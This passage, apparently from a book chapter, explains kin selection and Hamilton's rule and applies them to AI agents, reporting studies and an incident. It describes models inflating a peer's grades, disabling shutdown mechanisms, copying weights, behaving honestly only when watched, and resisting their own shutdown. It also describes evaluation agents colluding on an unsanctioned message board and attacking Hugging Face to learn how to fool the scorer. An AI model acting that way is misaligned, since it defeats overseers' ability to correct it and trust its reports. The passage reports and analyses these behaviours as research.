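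A beehive has more room for conflict because its workers aren't identical. A male honeybee develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of genes, all of which he passes to every daughter. Workers with the same father therefore have a relatedness of 3/4. But a queen usually mates with ten or more males, and workers with different fathers have a relatedness of only 1/4. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into sons. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, and to the queen's son it is 1/4. To another worker's son it averages

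1/8 + 1/(4n)

if n males fathered equal shares of the workers. With ten fathers, this is 0.15.

A worker's genes would therefore spread most if she laid eggs herself and stopped the other workers from laying. In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks used this reasoning to explain why workers should prevent one another from reproducing. The formula falls below 1/4 when the queen has mated with more than two males. Honeybee workers do eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, but if the queen dies and the colony can't replace her, many workers start laying. Cooperation in a hive thus depends partly on workers stopping one another from reproducing, and their average relatedness is well below that of human siblings.

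### What could replace relatedness

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section can show how much two agents need to care about each other before they cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Suppose each agent wants to maximize its own points plus r times the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3r to an agent and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if r is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5r and defecting is worth 1 + r, so cooperating is better if r is above 1/4.

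| Weight on the other's points | Cooperate or defect against a cooperator | Cooperate or defect against a defector | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | Always defect |
| 1/2 | 4.5 or 5 | 2.5 or 1.5 | Do the opposite of the other |
| 3/4 | 5.25 or 5 | 3.75 or 1.75 | Always cooperate |
| 1 | 6 or 5 | 5 or 2 | Always cooperate |

These thresholds come from applying Hamilton's rule twice. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and gives the other 3, so r must exceed 2/3. An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and gives the other 4, so r must exceed 1/4. When r is above 2/3, cooperation is the best reply to either move, even if the agents never meet again.

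The table describes agents that want each other to do well. Selection can produce a similar result in agents without that goal, because relatives tend to inherit the same strategy. Suppose r is the chance that a player's partner shares its strategy through descent. A rare defector among cooperators then gets 1 with probability r and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4r. This is less than the 3 that cooperators get when r exceeds 1/2. The threshold differs from the table's because an agent's goal is distinct from the process that shaped it, even when biologists use the same letter for both.

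For artificial agents, the obvious replacement for shared genes is shared code, but shared code doesn't determine what each agent is trying to achieve. Two copies of a language model can have opposing goals even though their weights are identical, which seems to put r at 1, as in the cells of a body. For example, if a company uses one copy to buy steel and its supplier uses another to sell it, every pound the first copy saves comes out of the supplier's revenue.

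Copies with identical instructions can still conflict. Suppose two copies of the coffee-fetching robot reach the kitchen door together, each with the goal "I deliver the coffee". This goal is self-regarding because "I" refers to a different robot in each copy, and only one of them can succeed. If they instead have the shared-outcome goal "the coffee is delivered", either robot can let the other deliver it and still achieve its goal. A robot from another manufacturer, running different software, could also have this goal. In the table, a shared-outcome goal corresponds to a weight of 1 and a purely self-regarding goal to a weight of 0, whatever code the agents run.

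Shared goals don't remove every difficulty. Both robots might wait for the other to act, or they might disagree about whether the customer wants milk. Talking can usually solve these problems of coordination and information, but a conflict over who gets the reward would remain even if both robots knew everything.

Copies have one reason to cooperate that strangers lack. Two copies that receive the same input and use no randomness will make the same choice, so each will get 3 points for cooperating or 1 for defecting, and neither can get 5 by defecting alone. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that equally rational players should see this and cooperate, which he called superrationality. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, an agent can expect 3q points when it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q) when it defects, so cooperating is better if q is above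 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Many game theorists object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting still gains 1 or 2 points whatever the copy does. When Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends, with the same payoffs in dollars, 14 defected.

### Rewards that count relatives

Programmers can also choose r directly. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each reinforcement learner a "genotype", a short list of numbers standing for genes. The similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their lists match. An agent with the list 1, 1, 1, 1 and one with 1, 1, 1, 0 have a similarity of 3/4. The reward for agent i is its own payoff plus every other agent's, weighted by similarity:

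Rᵢ = Pᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼPⱼ

In their first experiment, 64 agents played prisoner's dilemmas against every agent in the group, including themselves. Each agent had a different genotype of six genes with two variants each. An agent that cooperated lost c, and its opponent gained b. The agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see anyone's genotype. Each learned by trial and error how much reward followed each action against each opponent, much as the model-free rat learns the value of a press.

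The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When Rosseau and colleagues rewarded them only for their own payoffs, the agents all defected. Every agent ran the same learning algorithm in both versions, so the difference in behavior must have come from the weights in the reward.

In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart and had to use one strategy for all of them. There were eight groups of eight, each with its own three-gene genotype, and an agent had nine neighbours on average. If an agent is ten times as likely to be linked to a given member of its own group as to a given outsider, about five of its nine neighbours share its whole genotype, and its average similarity to all nine is about 0.75. If links ignore group membership, the average falls to about 0.49. An agent should therefore accept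 a larger loss to cooperate when it lives mostly among relatives. Rosseau and colleagues found more cooperation when groups mixed less, which fits the biological idea that animals that stay near their birthplace end up helping kin. Agents also cooperated without the shared rewards, but less.

These results show that simple learners can find the behaviour that a reward favours. They don't show kin selection, because no agent reproduced or died. The similarity measure also differs from Hamilton's relatedness in a way that favours cooperation. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, so a typical stranger counts as 0. In these experiments, each gene has two variants, so two random genotypes match at half their positions on average and a typical stranger counts as 1/2. If c/b is 0.4, an agent should, by this measure, cooperate with 42 of the 64 agents, including itself.

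Partial similarity allows relationships that fixed teams rule out. In an example from Rosseau and colleagues, agent A shares 60 per cent of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If cooperation benefits only agents that share more than 50 per cent of their genes, A cooperates with both, and B and C remain enemies. A might then mediate between them or help one to destroy the other. Rosseau and colleagues plan to look for such behaviour in a video game where agents gather food, fight, reproduce and mutate.

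They were building on an older proposal by Abrantes and colleagues to replace the usual "team" in reinforcement learning, whose members share everything, with a "family", whose members cooperate according to the genes they share. The reward was meant to rise whenever an agent's genes survived and reproduced, so that learning alone could achieve what evolution and learning achieve together. As Rosseau and colleagues describe it, at every time step an agent receives a reward equal to the sum of its genetic similarities to all living agents, including itself. An agent with two living relatives, each half similar to it, would receive 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. In two simple simulated worlds, agents trained this way survived and reproduced better than agents produced by an advanced evolutionary algorithm. Unlike any animal, these agents are rewarded directly for inclusive fitness, but they may learn to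 pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let evolution shape the reward instead. Their agents played in groups of five. In one game they collected apples, which stopped growing unless somebody left the orchard to clean the water supply, and cleaning earned nothing. Each agent had a small network that added a private reward based on how well all five players were doing. In theory, such networks won't evolve to reward altruism if players mix at random, since selfish players exploit generous ones. Wang and colleagues therefore tried grouping cooperative agents together. In an alternative design, all five players used the same reward network, which was selected by the group's total score. This works for much the same reason as selecting hens for breeding by cage rather than individually.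 They report that it solved the dilemma without anyone designing the motive by hand.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

Nobody has written down reward weights for a language model's relatives, but researchers can tell a model that it is playing against itself and see what changes. Long and Teplica (2025) did this in *The AI in the Mirror*, using a 20-round public-goods game like the one in the previous section. Each player received 10 points per round, and the shared pool again grew by 60 per cent. With two players, each point contributed leaves the giver 0.2 points worse off and gives the other player 0.8. By Hamilton's rule, a player that puts a weight of more than 1/4 on its partner's points should contribute everything.

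In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the model itself. It also told the model to put collective welfare first, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. The second study reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and no longer reminded models of the opponent's name each round. The table shows how many more points per round a model gave when it was told it was playing itself than when it was told it was playing another AI agent.

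| Model | Study 1, both told to serve the collective | Study 1, both told to serve themselves | Study 2, both collective | Study 2, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the name made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less generous. Most of this effect disappeared in the second study. Both of Llama's differences and Qwen3's difference under the selfish prompt changed sign, so the effect depended heavily on the procedure. The constant reminders may have contributed to the effect. In one game, Claude counted them and remarked on the seventh. Long and Teplica report that only five or six of the nine combinations of prompts gave statistically significant differences.

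The third study used groups of four real copies, all with the same prompt. With this information, Claude gave as many as 2.5 more points when told to serve the collective, and showed no significant change when told to serve itself. Qwen3 gave as many as 2.5 more points when told to serve itself. Llama began to defect earlier under that same instruction, and GPT-4o showed no significant change under any prompt.

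If models had treated their copies' points as their own, or reasoned that a copy would match their choice, they would have contributed more in every condition, which they did not. Long and Teplica suspect that models were responding to what they knew about the opponent's abilities, since some wrote that both players were AIs with similar reasoning skills. A clever opponent might be a good partner or a dangerous one. Models were also told which model they were playing but not what instructions it had, and a copy told to be selfish is a poor partner for one told to be generous.

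### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a study from two University of California campuses, found that some models went much further to protect another AI system. The researchers gave eight models routine work that would lead to another model's shutdown if they did it honestly. A model might have to grade a peer whose answers fell below the pass mark, or clear files off a server that held the peer's weights. The model had no instruction to protect its peer, and learned only that the peer existed and how the two had worked together before.

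Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI model. They inflated its marks, disabled the mechanism for shutting it down or copied its weights elsewhere, and some behaved honestly only when they thought someone was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal. Models also protected others that had been uncooperative, though less often. The presence of another model also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials with another model present and 1 per cent without one.

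*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low mark, and found no significant difference between the two across four models. This doesn't prove that models treat people and machines alike, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared code or a shared kind makes AI systems loyal to each other, as kinship might. The replication also confirmed that models protect good colleagues more than bad ones. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

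Potter's team lists several explanations, according to Kahn. A model might be playing a loyal colleague, repeating patterns from its training text, or overapplying a rule against causing harm. It might also have a real motive to preserve others. The researchers say they don't know which is right. The human comparison fits the first three explanations at least as well as the last, since people often write about loyalty to workmates and safety training discourages harm to anyone. The effect of shared history resembles reciprocity more than kinship, since relatedness doesn't depend on how well two relatives have worked together.

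Shutdown experiments have often emphasised the task so strongly that a model could resist shutdown just to finish it. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. Finishing the assigned work also meant letting the colleague be shut down, so commitment to the task can't easily explain the sabotage. Telling models that the colleague's weights are safely backed up and will run again tomorrow could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. A model that was trying to prevent harm should then mark honestly, while one that was playing the role of a loyal friend might still cheat.

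### Unplanned cooperation in July 2026

The largest known case of cooperation between copies is the Hugging Face incident mentioned earlier. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI-safety group.

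On 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a message board. Within hours more than 50 agents were using it, and one responded, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents handed out assignments and passed work on to successors. Some with the same task teamed up with their "exact duplicates".

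Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that nobody could solve honestly, so they wanted a general way to get a pass from the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the investigation, that agents cited this motive more often than any other when reasoning about whether to join in. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

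A general trick is useful to every agent that learns it, and an agent loses almost nothing by sharing it. Agents with purely selfish goals might pool their research if they expected something back. It is harder to explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice".

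Some of the sacrifices may have been small, because agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway had little to lose. Suppose such an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and by giving it up can raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The others gain one expected pass in total, so the sacrifice is worthwhile for any agent that puts a weight of more than 0.05 on another's success, which is less than half the relatedness of first cousins. Mother Jones reports that one agent wrote "We should obey collective" but tried to delay before joining an experiment that would make it fail. An agent whose only goal was the shared outcome would have had no reason to stall over its own failure.

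Shared weights probably made cooperation easier, since copies write and reason alike, but they weren't necessary. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, but Greenblatt estimates that about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. All these agents faced the same obstacle. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If agents that pooled their findings earned more reward, training would have strengthened the habit, though nobody has shown that this happened.

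The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. They also studied only agents that used the board, at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched, so they couldn't tell how often agents that find one another choose to cooperate. The agents' interests also didn't conflict, because one agent could pass without preventing another from passing. Researchers could rerun a harmless version in which only one agent can pass, with copies of one model in some groups and a mixture of models in others. Copies that still shared what they found would have to care about more than their own results.
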